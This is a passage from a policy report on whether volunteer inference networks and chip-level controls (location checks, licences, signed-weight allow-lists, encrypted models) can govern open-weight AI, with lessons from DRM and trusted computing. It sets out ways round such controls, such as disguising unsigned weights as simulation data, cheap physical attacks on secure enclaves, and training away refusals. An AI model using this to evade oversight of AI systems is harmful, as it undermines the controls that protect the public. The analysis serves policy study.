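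In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on Petals by planning the whole network at once. Their scheduler keeps each copy of a model within one region and uses as few machines as possible, because sending data between machines can take longer than the computation. It handled up to 3.6 times as many requests as an earlier system. The test machines, which the paper calls volunteer nodes, were seven gaming graphics cards in data centres, about 10 ms apart, so home computers with worse connections would probably do less well.

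Mesh LLM splits a model only when no single machine can hold it, and the split leaves out machines more than 80 ms away. With mixture-of-experts models, each machine instead holds the shared parts of the model and some of the experts, and answers alone. Machines then don't have to wait for each other, but each answer can draw only on the experts its machine holds, which may make the answer worse.

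SwarmLLM, still in an early test version in September 2026, has run a model with 14 billion weights across three machines on two continents. Parallax was tested with a 32-billion-weight model. Stored at 4 bits per weight, either model would fit on one gaming graphics card. The tests show that a model can be split across machines, but they are weak evidence that volunteers can run models too large for one person's hardware. Another program, exo, mainly connects devices that one person or group already owns, so it often involves no strangers.

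The best evidence of heavy public use comes from AI Horde, whose volunteers each load a whole model, rather than part of one, and collect jobs from a central queue. In March 2023 its founder reported about 356,000 images and 45,000 texts a day (dbzer0, 2023, *State of the AI Horde*). AI Horde's own counter later showed a total of 110.5 million completed image requests.

Its text output was much smaller, at 112.8 million tokens in the month before the 2023 report. AISI allowed a model roughly that many for a single attempt on its simulated company network. Use may have grown since, but these figures suggest that volunteer networks matter more for images, including abusive ones, than for long cyberattacks.

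### Who could be held responsible?

| Who | What they control | What they can learn about a request |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the software | New versions and default settings | Nothing |
| Operator of a central queue | Which jobs run | The prompt |
| Operator of a directory or entry point | How newcomers find the network | Internet addresses |
| Operator of a reward scheme | Who earns what | Accounts and amounts |
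| Volunteer with a whole model | Their own machine | The prompt and the result |
| Volunteer with the first layers | Their own machine | The prompt, with some effort |
| Volunteer with middle layers | Their own machine | Lists of numbers with no obvious meaning |

The operator of a central queue is the easiest to regulate. AI Horde's servers receive a user's prompt before any volunteer does, so its operator can refuse the prompt much as the operator of a hosted endpoint can. The operator is also easy to identify, because NLnet, a foundation that funded the project with European Commission support, names it as Haidra.

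An entry point gives a regulator less control. New copies of SwarmLLM join the public network through a machine whose address is built into the software. Shutting down that machine would make it harder for new members to join, but existing members store one another's addresses, and anyone can set up another entry point.

Payments would leave records that investigators could trace, but these volunteer networks hardly use them. Borzunov and colleagues proposed reward points for Petals. AI Horde gives its volunteers "kudos", which move their own requests up the queue and which nobody can buy or sell, according to AI Horde's *Our Mission*. SwarmLLM records credits, but they don't affect the service. A network that paid volunteers in ordinary money would need a bank or payment company, which could identify the volunteers.

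Volunteers are the hardest group to hold responsible fairly. Laws against assisting a crime usually require the helper to know something about it, and a volunteer who runs only layers 20 to 30 of a model can't tell whether it is writing a recipe or a fraudulent email. Some may not realise that they are serving strangers. SwarmLLM joins the public network by default, and even in private mode, which keeps the owner's prompts on trusted machines, the owner's hardware still processes other people's requests. A volunteer who runs a whole image model could see what it produces, because the finished picture exists on their computer.

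Developers can argue that their software is a general tool. Borzunov and colleagues saw little direct harm in Petals because every model on it was already public. This defence is reasonable for models that people could run anyway, but weaker if people can afford to run a dangerous model only because of the network.

### What happened to file-sharing networks

The music industry faced a similar choice of targets. Napster, launched in 1999, let users copy songs directly from one another, but its own servers held the index of who had which song. Record companies sued Napster, American courts ordered it to block infringing files, and it shut down its service in 2001.

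Grokster distributed file-sharing software without running a central index. Lower courts ruled that it wasn't liable for what its users copied. In 2005 the US Supreme Court disagreed, because there was evidence that the company had encouraged copyright infringement. Grokster closed later that year. BitTorrent, which works without a central company, remains in use. Rights holders pursued websites that listed its files. They also sued thousands of users of file-sharing networks, whose internet addresses other participants could see, but file sharing continued.

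Like Napster, AI Horde has a central service that a court could shut down. Petals and SwarmLLM are closer to BitTorrent, and their developers would mainly be at risk if they promoted the software for crime, as Grokster promoted its software for illegal copying.

But inference networks are more fragile than file-sharing networks. Someone who has downloaded a song can keep it after everyone else leaves, while a split model stops working as soon as nobody offers one of its layers. Borzunov and colleagues simulated a network of 206 machines that came and went over the day. When the machines chose their layers at random and never adjusted, the network usually couldn't form a complete chain. Petals largely solved this by having machines switch to layers in short supply, but it still needed enough volunteers to keep donating electricity. A legal campaign that frightened away many volunteers could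 therefore stop a network from running a large model, though it wouldn't stop people from running copies on their own.

### Do these networks defeat oversight?

Volunteer networks remove one important control, because when a network has no operator, nobody can refuse a request on behalf of everyone in it. Identity checks at cloud providers don't cover such a network either.

However, public networks have to let strangers find them, so officials can find them too. Petals had a public web page listing the models on its network, and BigScience's *Releases* explain that models added by volunteers appeared there automatically. Kalavai's *Public Petals Swarm*, a guide to joining, adds that the page showed how much each participant contributed and whether all of a model's layers were available. Anyone could get the same information from Petals with a short program. A government would have known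 more about Petals than it knows about models on rented servers, where it has to ask a provider who usually doesn't know.

A list of machines doesn't reveal the prompts, but some participants can read them. The developers of Petals warn that other people in the public network process users' data, and advise using a private network for anything sensitive. A researcher or police officer could volunteer a machine to run the model's first layers and read the requests passing through it, subject to interception law. SwarmLLM offers a mode that keeps the first and last layers on the user's own machine, which adds delay. If it works as described, volunteers could no longer read the text.

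A participant's faulty or malicious machine can also return false numbers, which might cause the model to write code that fails. Borzunov and colleagues suggest sending test requests to catch such machines, or running the same request through separate chains of machines and comparing the answers. Both methods make cheating riskier but don't rule it out, and the second at least doubles the computing. The problem affects attackers who depend on strangers' machines as well as honest users.

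For most people who want to misuse a large model, renting a server is easier than using a volunteer network. An H100, which can run gpt-oss-120b, rents for about two dollars an hour, and the prompts don't pass through strangers' computers. Even a private network among friends has little advantage over a server they rent together, unless they already own the GPUs.

This could change if governments required identity checks for everyone who rents even a few data-centre chips. Some users would then accept a slower volunteer network to avoid the check, most plausibly for models that need only a handful of nearby machines. The checks would still make K3 much harder to use anonymously, because sixty volunteers with top gaming cards would be hard to find and the model would take hours to answer.

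## Can chips be made to refuse unapproved models?

Identity checks at cloud companies don't cover chips that people own, whether they use them alone or lend them to a volunteer network. A control built into the chip would stay with it wherever the owner took it. Such controls, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, can be part of the chip or of its firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages it. Nvidia's data-centre chips can already help show where they are. Making a chip refuse an unapproved model is much harder, and proposals for it are far less developed.

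### Five things a chip could control

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms on a four-level scale from currently deployable to speculative, the same scale used in the later review of inference. The table sorts the chip-level proposals by what they control.

| What the mechanism controls | How it would work | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is | The chip answers timed messages from servers in known places | Near-term in software; needs research to resist tampering |
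| How long it may run | The chip slows or stops when a signed licence runs out | Requires research and development |
| How many chips may be linked | The chip exchanges data quickly only with an approved group | Speculative |
| What it reports | The chip counts its operations and signs the total | Requires research and development |
| Which weights it runs | The chip checks a signature before it loads a model | Not among the twenty |

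Only the signature check would distinguish one model from another. The other mechanisms treat a chatbot, an attack tool and a weather forecast alike.

A location check relies on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in mainland China. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the key. Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari cites, estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

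The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed "offline licensing" in a 2024 study by Kulp and colleagues. A chip would need a signed licence, and the chip's performance would fall to 1% of normal when the licence expired. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a product that unlocks features of a processor after the sale. In a more drastic design by Petrie, thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip would each shut off an essential circuit once a usage allowance ran out. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

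The authority could disable a smuggled chip by not renewing its licence. Licences are much less useful against misuse by a lawful owner. An H100 working at full speed for a month performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations, and the 100-million-token intrusion attempt needs 0.3% of that. Any allowance large enough for ordinary business use would therefore cover hundreds of intrusion attempts.

Limits on linking chips are meant to stop large training runs. RAND's version would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of partners. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) discusses a limit of 1 GB per second on connections outside the set. Inference needs far less bandwidth between chips than training. When Petals ran BLOOM, each machine passed on about 14 KB per token, so a link of 1 GB per second could carry some 70,000 tokens per second. The limit is also becoming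 less effective against training, because start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power use. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a control because people can access them through the firmware. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed a stronger mechanism called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A second processor, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip, would monitor all the instructions and data that pass in and out. If someone broke the seal, the second processor would erase its keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

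FlexHEG could enforce many rules, including conditions on how people deploy a model, so it is the most plausible basis for a check on weights. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure. They also think that fully automatic compliance checks on the device are unlikely to work, partly because other countries would see them as violating their sovereignty.

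### How a chip would check a model

Phones and games consoles already check signatures before they run software, and a chip could use the same method for weights:

1. An approving body tests a model and computes a hash of its weights, a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. It signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret.
2. The chipmaker builds the matching public key into every chip. Anyone can use the public key to confirm a signature, but not to create one.
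3. When a user loads a model, a protected part of the chip computes the hash again and checks the signature. It might also check whether the approving body has since withdrawn its approval.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip loads the weights into memory that other programs can't change. Without this protection, a user could load an approved model and then overwrite it.
5. If the signature is missing or wrong, the chip refuses the file or runs it very slowly.

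The check itself would take little time. If the chip processed 5 GB a second, it would need about 13 seconds for gpt-oss-120b.

This would restore two powers that developers lose when they publish weights. Users could no longer train away a model's refusals, because the altered weights wouldn't match the signature. The approving body could also withdraw a dangerous model, at least from chips that regularly fetched an updated list. But the chip would check only the model file, not what users ask the model, so it wouldn't stop someone from talking an approved model into helping with a crime.

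The approving body would also have to protect its private key as long as the chips remained in use. Anyone who stole it could approve any model. If the chipmaker had fixed the public key in the hardware, nobody could replace it on chips already sold.

### Why an allow-list is hard to enforce

A graphics processor has no built-in way to recognize a model. It receives blocks of numbers and instructions to multiply them, as it does for games, video editing and scientific simulations. A user could run unsigned weights by labeling them as simulation data and writing a program that multiplies them in the right order.

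To close this gap, the chip would have to accept only approved programs as well as approved weights. Programmers could no longer run their own code on it without permission. A milder rule would slow down all unapproved matrix multiplication, but a single user needs little of it. At 1% of its peak, an H100 still performs about 10^13 operations a second. The larger gpt-oss model needs about 10^10 operations per token, so the slowed chip could still do the arithmetic for nearly a thousand tokens a second.

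If the rule also cut the chip's memory speed to 1%, the H100 could still read about 33 GB a second, enough for roughly 12 tokens a second from the same model, which is faster than most people read. The limit would hinder AI agents more, since an intrusion attempt by a model with 40 billion active weights would take nine days instead of 22 hours. It would also make a physicist's simulation up to a hundred times slower.

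A chip that ran only signed weights also couldn't train models, because each training step changes the weights and nobody can sign the new ones in advance. The chipmaker could add a training mode that accepts unsigned weights, but every training step starts by running the model on some text, which is inference. A user could switch to training mode, collect the outputs and skip the rest of the step.

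Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a model needs a new signature whenever someone rounds it from 16 bits to 4, fine-tunes it on a hospital's records, or converts it for another program. The Manhattan Institute counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen alone. Spending one hour on each would keep about 75 examiners busy for a year, and an hour is far too short to test a model for dangerous abilities.

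The approving body could instead accept any file that closely resembles an approved one. That would admit harmless variants, but also some of the most worrying ones. Removing a model's refusals takes little training, so the altered weights may be closer to the original than those of a harmless compressed copy.

Someone would also have to decide who may approve models. If each country approved its own, each chip would need a way to determine which country's list applied, and its owner would have a reason to fake its location. If chips accepted signatures from any of several governments, approval from the most permissive one would be enough. Petrie and colleagues suggest that operating licences could require approval from most or all of a group of governments. That would prevent one country from disabling everyone else's chips, but the process seems far too slow to approve thousands of new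 model variants a week.

These problems are smaller in a commercial data centre. A host that serves five models to a million customers needs only five signatures, and an auditor could verify from its chips that they ran only those models. The host also has a contract, a reputation and a building that the auditor can visit. A hobbyist who tries a new fine-tuned model every evening needs far more signatures and has none of these.

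### Encrypting a closed model

It is much easier to make a secret model run only on chosen chips. The developer sends a customer encrypted weights, and the developer's server releases the decryption key only to a chip with a valid attestation. The customer can use the model but can't read or copy the weights.

Companies can already buy most of the parts for this. Intel offers a service that checks attestations from Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, and cites the value of AI models as one reason to use it. Ansari, relying on a 2025 paper, reports that Nvidia's protections didn't yet cover work spread across several chips. Intel's documentation now lists attestation for groups of chips as well as single ones, so part of that limit no longer applies.

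A developer can encrypt a model so that it runs only on chips the developer chooses, because the file is useless without the key. For published models such as Kimi K3, it is too late to do this, because other people already have unencrypted copies of the weights. An allow-list for these models would work only if every chip that could run them enforced it.

Encryption could still reduce the number of models that developers publish openly. Hospitals and banks often want to run a model on their own machines to keep their data private, and an encrypted model would let them do that while keeping its refusals intact. They would then have less need for open-weight models. Encryption would not help researchers who want to study or change the weights.

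### When the owner attacks the chip

Restrictions on a chip in someone's home have to withstand tampering by its owner. According to RAND's study, the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed those features for cloud companies whose customers share a machine, where the attacker is usually far away.

In 2025 researchers showed that physical attacks on trusted execution environments can be cheap. Battering RAM defeated the memory protection of Intel and AMD server processors with a device that cost about $50. TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from newer Intel and AMD systems. The researchers could then use these keys to pass off unprotected machines as protected ones, including machines with Nvidia's AI chips.

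Ansari argues that imperfect protection is enough if cheating costs companies more than complying, and if a state that tampers with its chips leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Even a state would struggle to open and probe thousands of chips one by one.

That argument works well for large clusters but poorly for self-hosted models. A home user has to defeat only one chip, and even K3 needs only sixteen chips. The user can take as long as necessary, and no inspector will check the chip for tampering. If the weakness were in the firmware, the first person to find it could publish a program that unlocks the same type of chip for everyone.

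Breaking the model allow-list on a protected chip frees only that machine to run unapproved models. But if someone extracts an encrypted model from a single chip, they can publish the weights, which makes the protection on every other chip useless for that model.

### Old chips, gaming cards and other processors

A new lock applies only to chips made after it has been designed. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began at the end of 2026, the locks would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Open models that fit on a gaming card have recently trailed the best models by months.

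Chips without the lock would keep working in the meantime. A manufacturer could add some checks to existing chips through a firmware update, but owners could decline to install it and run downloaded models offline. Once new chips refused some models, second-hand chips without the lock would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to run those models.

An effective allow-list would also have to cover nearly every powerful computer, not only data-centre chips. Gaming cards run models with up to about 40 billion weights, and Apple's laptops can hold gpt-oss-120b. Even a desktop computer with an ordinary processor and no graphics card could in principle produce about 30 tokens a second with gpt-oss-120b, if it had 96 GB of memory that delivered 90 GB a second. This is because the processor reads less than 3 GB of the model's weights for each token.

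Governments would need the chipmakers' cooperation too. The United States can give orders to Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple, but not to Huawei, which makes AI chips in China. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival country's chip development. Chips that refused to run unapproved models would give foreign buyers another reason to look for a different supplier. Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may end before the controls are ready.

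### What Nvidia and Congress have done so far

The mechanisms that companies and lawmakers are adopting address smuggling. In December 2025 Nvidia presented software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that reports on the condition and location of its data-centre chips. Customers install a small program that, according to Nvidia, streams data to a cloud service. The software estimates location from communication delays with the company's servers, according to an Nvidia official cited in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

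Nvidia's monitoring software can't switch a chip off or change what it does. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it also records how busy each chip and its memory are. Those readings could reveal that a chip is running something demanding, but they don't identify the model. Jacobs also doubts that the software will do much against smuggling while customers can decline to install it.

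Nvidia has since made the software less optional. It first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites but has disclosed no penalties.

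TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't given a start date. Fleet Intelligence runs on three generations of data-centre chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), and gaming cards are not listed as supported. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin support its cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine.

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. A bipartisan group introduced it in the House of Representatives in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which includes software, firmware and hardware as well as periodic on-site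 inspections.

A company could therefore comply without changing its chips. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, presents this as an advantage for data centres without an internet connection. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment off site before the auditors arrived. This is a fair criticism of inspections on their own, but the Commerce Department could instead choose timed signals, which are harder to evade.

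In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia later decided to require foreign customers to use location software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

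On 3 December 2026, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The sources said the two acts had changed very little. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Congress had not published the final text as of 4 December.

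The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict chip sales rather than require changes to the chips themselves. It would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling chips of the Blackwell generation or better to China and other countries of concern, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips abroad. Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version as a permanent ban. Checking the published text is the only way to settle which is right.

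Neither bill, as described so far, would require chips to check or refuse models. The location requirement applies to chips abroad, so it would not affect an American running a model at home. American export limits have covered some of the fastest gaming cards, so a foreign buyer might one day own a card that has to verify which country it is in, but the card would still run any model the owner loaded.

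Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This would give the government a way to disable diverted chips, which the Chip Security Act does not. But the licence would cover only the chip, so the owner of a licensed chip could still run any model on it.

### Registering chips and capping clusters

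Some proposals would track chips instead of making them refuse anything. A registry would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner from the factory to the scrapyard. Ansari rates this as near-term because fewer than two dozen factories made such chips in 2023. A registry would make a chip's owner easier to find after a crime, but only if investigators already knew which chip to look for, and a harmful message doesn't include the number of the chip that generated it.

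The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would require any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s to be registered and monitored. A gaming card such as the RTX 4090 has about a third of the processing performance of an H100, so a person would need nearly fifty to reach the limit. A single card or a laptop would be far below it.

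The limit is almost exactly the amount of hardware needed to run the largest open models well. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sixteen H200s that ran a private copy of K3 would be at the limit, and one more would exceed it. A volunteer network of sixty top gaming cards, about the number needed to hold K3, would also exceed it if the treaty counted the network as one cluster, but inspectors would have trouble finding the cards in sixty homes.

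A cap of this size suits MIRI's purpose, since training a leading model on sixteen chips would take centuries. It does much less to limit people who use models that are already trained. On the baseline assumptions, someone with sixteen unmonitored H100s could make 17 intrusion attempts a day, and a single chip could produce all the weapons advice or abusive images one person wanted.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests a cap enforced by the chips. People could share weights freely, but a chip would limit the amount of computation for any job not identified through attestation. Small private jobs would stay private, while an operator running thousands of agents would have to identify the workload. The proposal would suit harms that require a lot of hardware, although the paper acknowledges that chips already in use are a problem.

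A cap low enough to cover harms that need only one chip would affect far more people than intended. Puri, whom Ansari cites, concludes that a threshold low enough to stop attacks with miniature AI systems would "significantly disrupt" harmless academic and business use. A student who analyses images overnight on a gaming card can easily use more computation than a criminal who asks a model for advice.

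## What do copy protection and trusted computing show?

Nobody yet sells an AI chip that blocks unapproved models, but the film, games and computer industries have built locks into their customers' equipment for decades. Some failed within weeks, and one held for more than twelve years.

### The owner as the adversary

Copy protection has to protect something from the machine's owner, whereas ordinary computer security protects the owner from outsiders. A DVD player must decrypt a film to show it, so the player has to contain the key, even though its owner isn't supposed to have it. A games console checks each game before running it, but the owner can open the case and interfere with the check. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) compares securing an Xbox to building a nuclear shelter that stands on hostile territory but must still open easily for anyone with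 the right key.

Many locks failed because their designers made mistakes. In *SoK*, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) blame implementation errors and poor security architecture for well-known attacks on circuit boards, including modchips, the add-on chips that let consoles run copied games. Better design can therefore make a lock last longer.

### How long the locks held

| Lock | Introduced | How it failed | Time it held |
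|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption (CSS) | 1996 | Programmers published DeCSS, which decrypts discs, in 1999 | About 3 years |
| HDCP, for video cables | 2000 | Someone posted the master key online in September 2010 | About 10 years |
| First iPhone | June 2007 | Hackers installed unapproved programs | Weeks |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | A researcher demonstrated a break of the original model in March 2026 | Over 12 years |
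| Nvidia's mining limit, first card | February 2021 | Nvidia released a driver without the full limit | Less than a month |
| Nvidia's mining limit, later cards | May 2021 | A mining company's software restored full speed on most of them in May 2022 | About a year |

HDCP encrypts video between a player and a television and lets each device check that the other is licensed, as Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains. Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed that anyone with the leaked key could generate valid keys for new devices. The leak probably mattered less than DeCSS did, and a passage quoted in Schneier (2010), *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, suggests a likely reason. Software could decrypt DVDs, but using the HDCP key took custom hardware, so Hollywood had to worry about black-market manufacturers rather than a free program. According to TechSpot, Intel told reporters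 that several hundred licensees would keep using HDCP and that the company could take legal action against makers of circumvention devices.

Game consoles have the best record, though only in recent generations. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019), who worked on the Xbox One's security at Microsoft, says that hackers had modified every earlier console since the first Atari to run pirated games, but that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had lasted almost six years. Hackers have since broken the PlayStation 4's protection. The Xbox One's was not broken until security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented his attack in 2026, long after Microsoft had released a newer console. According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the attack works only on the original model, not the later One S and One X, and each owner would have to alter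 the console's hardware.

The Xbox One's designers expected parts of its protection to fail. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes separately protected layers of software with changing keys, so that breaking one version didn't open later updates. There may also have been few people who wanted to break it. Commenters on Hacker News point out that Microsoft let owners switch on a developer mode and install their own programs, which removed a common reason for hacking a console. Forum comments are weak evidence of what hackers wanted, but the explanation is plausible.

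Phones have followed a similar course. Apple responded to the early iPhone hacks with repeated updates, and anyone who wanted to keep a hacked phone had to put off installing them. Some Android manufacturers let owners unlock their phones, but banking apps may then not run.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for restricting one kind of computation on a gaming card. In early 2021 miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on such cards, at about half speed. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) explains that the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would recognise Ethereum's mining algorithm. Nvidia did not limit the cards it had already sold.

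Within a month, Nvidia published a driver for developers that lacked part of the limit. Smith (2021) points out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew it but couldn't recall the copies people had downloaded. The company then made new cards that required a later driver. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) compares this change to the way consoles block old software.

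By August 2021 miners had found a way to reach about 70% of full speed on the limited cards. In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, released software that removed the limit from most of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose mining speed rose from 77 million to about 109 million calculations a second. The software did not remove the limit from two cards that had a newer version of it.

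Nvidia dropped the limit in October 2022, a few weeks after Ethereum stopped using mining. TechPowerUp concluded that falling cryptocurrency prices and the end of Ethereum mining had relieved the shortage, and that the limit had not. The limit may have reduced demand somewhat before then, since a card running at 70% earns less, but the price crash makes that effect hard to isolate.

Mining was also an easier target than AI. Ethereum miners all had to use the same published algorithm, because the network would reject any other result. Someone running a language model can rearrange the calculation in many ways and still get the same answer. Games use neural networks too, and Nvidia's announcement of the mining limit advertised AI image upscaling as a feature of its gaming cards. A driver that slowed all neural networks would therefore slow the games the cards are sold for.

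### One extraction supplies everyone

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers explained why a single break can do so much damage. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, make three assumptions about films, songs and programs sold to the mass market:

- some buyers will be able to get a copy out of any protection;
- people will copy things if they can and the things interest them;
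- fast connections link these people to one another.

If all three hold, one expert with one unprotected copy can supply everybody else, however well the lock works on other devices. The authors call the resulting networks of sharers "the darknet".

A method of breaking locks can spread in the same way. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if what someone learns by breaking one device lets them break all the others, and strong if that knowledge can't be applied elsewhere. CSS was weak, and the DeCSS code spread through websites, newsgroups and even on T-shirts, although American law banned such tools. The Xbox One is closer to the strong end, because even with a published method, each owner still has difficult work to do on their own console.

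Nobody has to extract open weights, because the developer has already published them without protection. The argument still matters for closed models that developers send in encrypted form to customers' chips. Biddle and colleagues exclude military and industrial secrets, which few people hold, so a closed model kept in a few data centres mostly falls outside their argument. If thousands of customers each receive an encrypted copy, the argument begins to apply to the model as it does to DVDs.

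How fast people can share copies also matters. Biddle and colleagues reason that even weak protection works well if people can copy only within small, isolated groups. Open models, by contrast, are in fast public libraries that anyone can search, although the largest files are still slow to share.

### Keeping content in and keeping programs out

A chip that refused to run unapproved models would resemble a console that refuses unsigned games. Both control which programs a device can run, whereas DVD encryption controls the copying of content. Breaking the protection on one DVD player can release a film to everyone, but breaking it on one console leaves the others locked.

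Keeping programs out can also be technically easier. Biddle and colleagues believed that tying software to a particular machine was easier than protecting films, because the device had to resist tampering but didn't have to hide a secret. A chip that checks signatures with a public key must also resist tampering but has no secret to hide. But they added that people had broken every software copy-protection system in use by then.

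A plan from the same period resembles a model allow-list more closely. Music and film companies wanted players to check each file for a hidden watermark and block marked files unless the user had a licence. Senator Fritz Hollings proposed a law to require copy protection in consumer electronics, but the bill failed.

Biddle and colleagues expected watermark checks to fail even if the law required them. Users could remove the watermarks or replace a software detector. A hardware detector would need a secret key, and if that key leaked, the hardware would be useless, even though its owner might expect to keep it for years. An allow-list of signed models avoids some of these problems. The chip can check a signature without holding a secret key, and it won't run a model whose signature has been removed.

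The commercial objection to watermark detectors still applies. A licensed DVD player could show films that an unlicensed one couldn't, so buyers got something in return for the lock. A watermark detector only restricted what a player could do, and a check that refused unapproved models would only restrict a graphics card. Buyers would choose cards without the check unless governments removed those cards from the market.

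### The trusted computing dispute

The most ambitious plan to build locks into ordinary computers grew out of an Intel project of the 1990s. According to *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), Intel put a serial number in its Pentium III processor, met public hostility, and then formed an alliance with Microsoft and others. The alliance, first called the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), designed the security chip now known as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

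The TPM stores hashes of the software that loads as a computer starts. It can release the key to a file only if the same software is running, and it can help attest to a remote server which software loaded. Microsoft planned to add protected memory and a locked-down mode to Windows through its Palladium project, later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). According to *Trusted Computing and NGSCB*, owners could have stayed in the ordinary mode, but some protected documents and media would have opened only in the locked-down one. A film company could then have sent its films only to computers running a player it approved.

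Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, objected that trusted computing would transfer control of a computer from its owner to whoever wrote its software. He expected companies to use that control to make it hard for customers to switch to competing products. For example, a law firm that held protected documents from a thousand clients might need each client's permission before it could change word processors.

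Anderson also feared censorship. He worried that courts might first order that computers delete child abuse images, then libellous documents, and that a dictator's police might eventually delete everything a dissident had written. He accepted that owners could turn the system off, but predicted that by 2008 they might lose access to so many files and services by doing so that few would.

In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA/Palladium/DRM* (2002), IBM researcher David Safford replied to an earlier version of Anderson's criticism, arguing that critics had confused the chip with Palladium and with copy protection. The chip answers requests from software and can't control what the computer runs. It has no list of approved programs, and its owner can disable it. Safford called copy protection "stupid" but valued the chip because it could protect his private keys from viruses. He also pointed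 out that its designers hadn't tried to secure it against its owner, which would have been much harder.

Safford was right about the chip, and Anderson's 2003 version describes it as a passive component. But Safford defended only the chip, while Anderson's main worry was what Microsoft and others would build on it. Safford compared the chip to encryption, which people can use for good or bad purposes. That comparison doesn't answer Anderson's worry, because a bank or film company could still demand proof that a customer was running approved software.

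TPM chips became common, but Microsoft never released Palladium as it had described it. IBM was selling laptops with a TPM by May 2002, Windows Vista used the chip for disk encryption in 2007, and Windows 11 has officially required one since 2021. Windows computers still run programs that Microsoft hasn't approved. Anderson's prediction has come true in some cases, since a few online games now won't start on computers with these security features turned off. Consoles and many phones have had much stricter controls from the start.

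A TPM can record which driver a computer loaded, but it can't detect which model a graphics card is running. The chips already in people's computers therefore don't provide a ready-made way to enforce an allow-list.

### Would AI chips meet the conditions for a durable lock?

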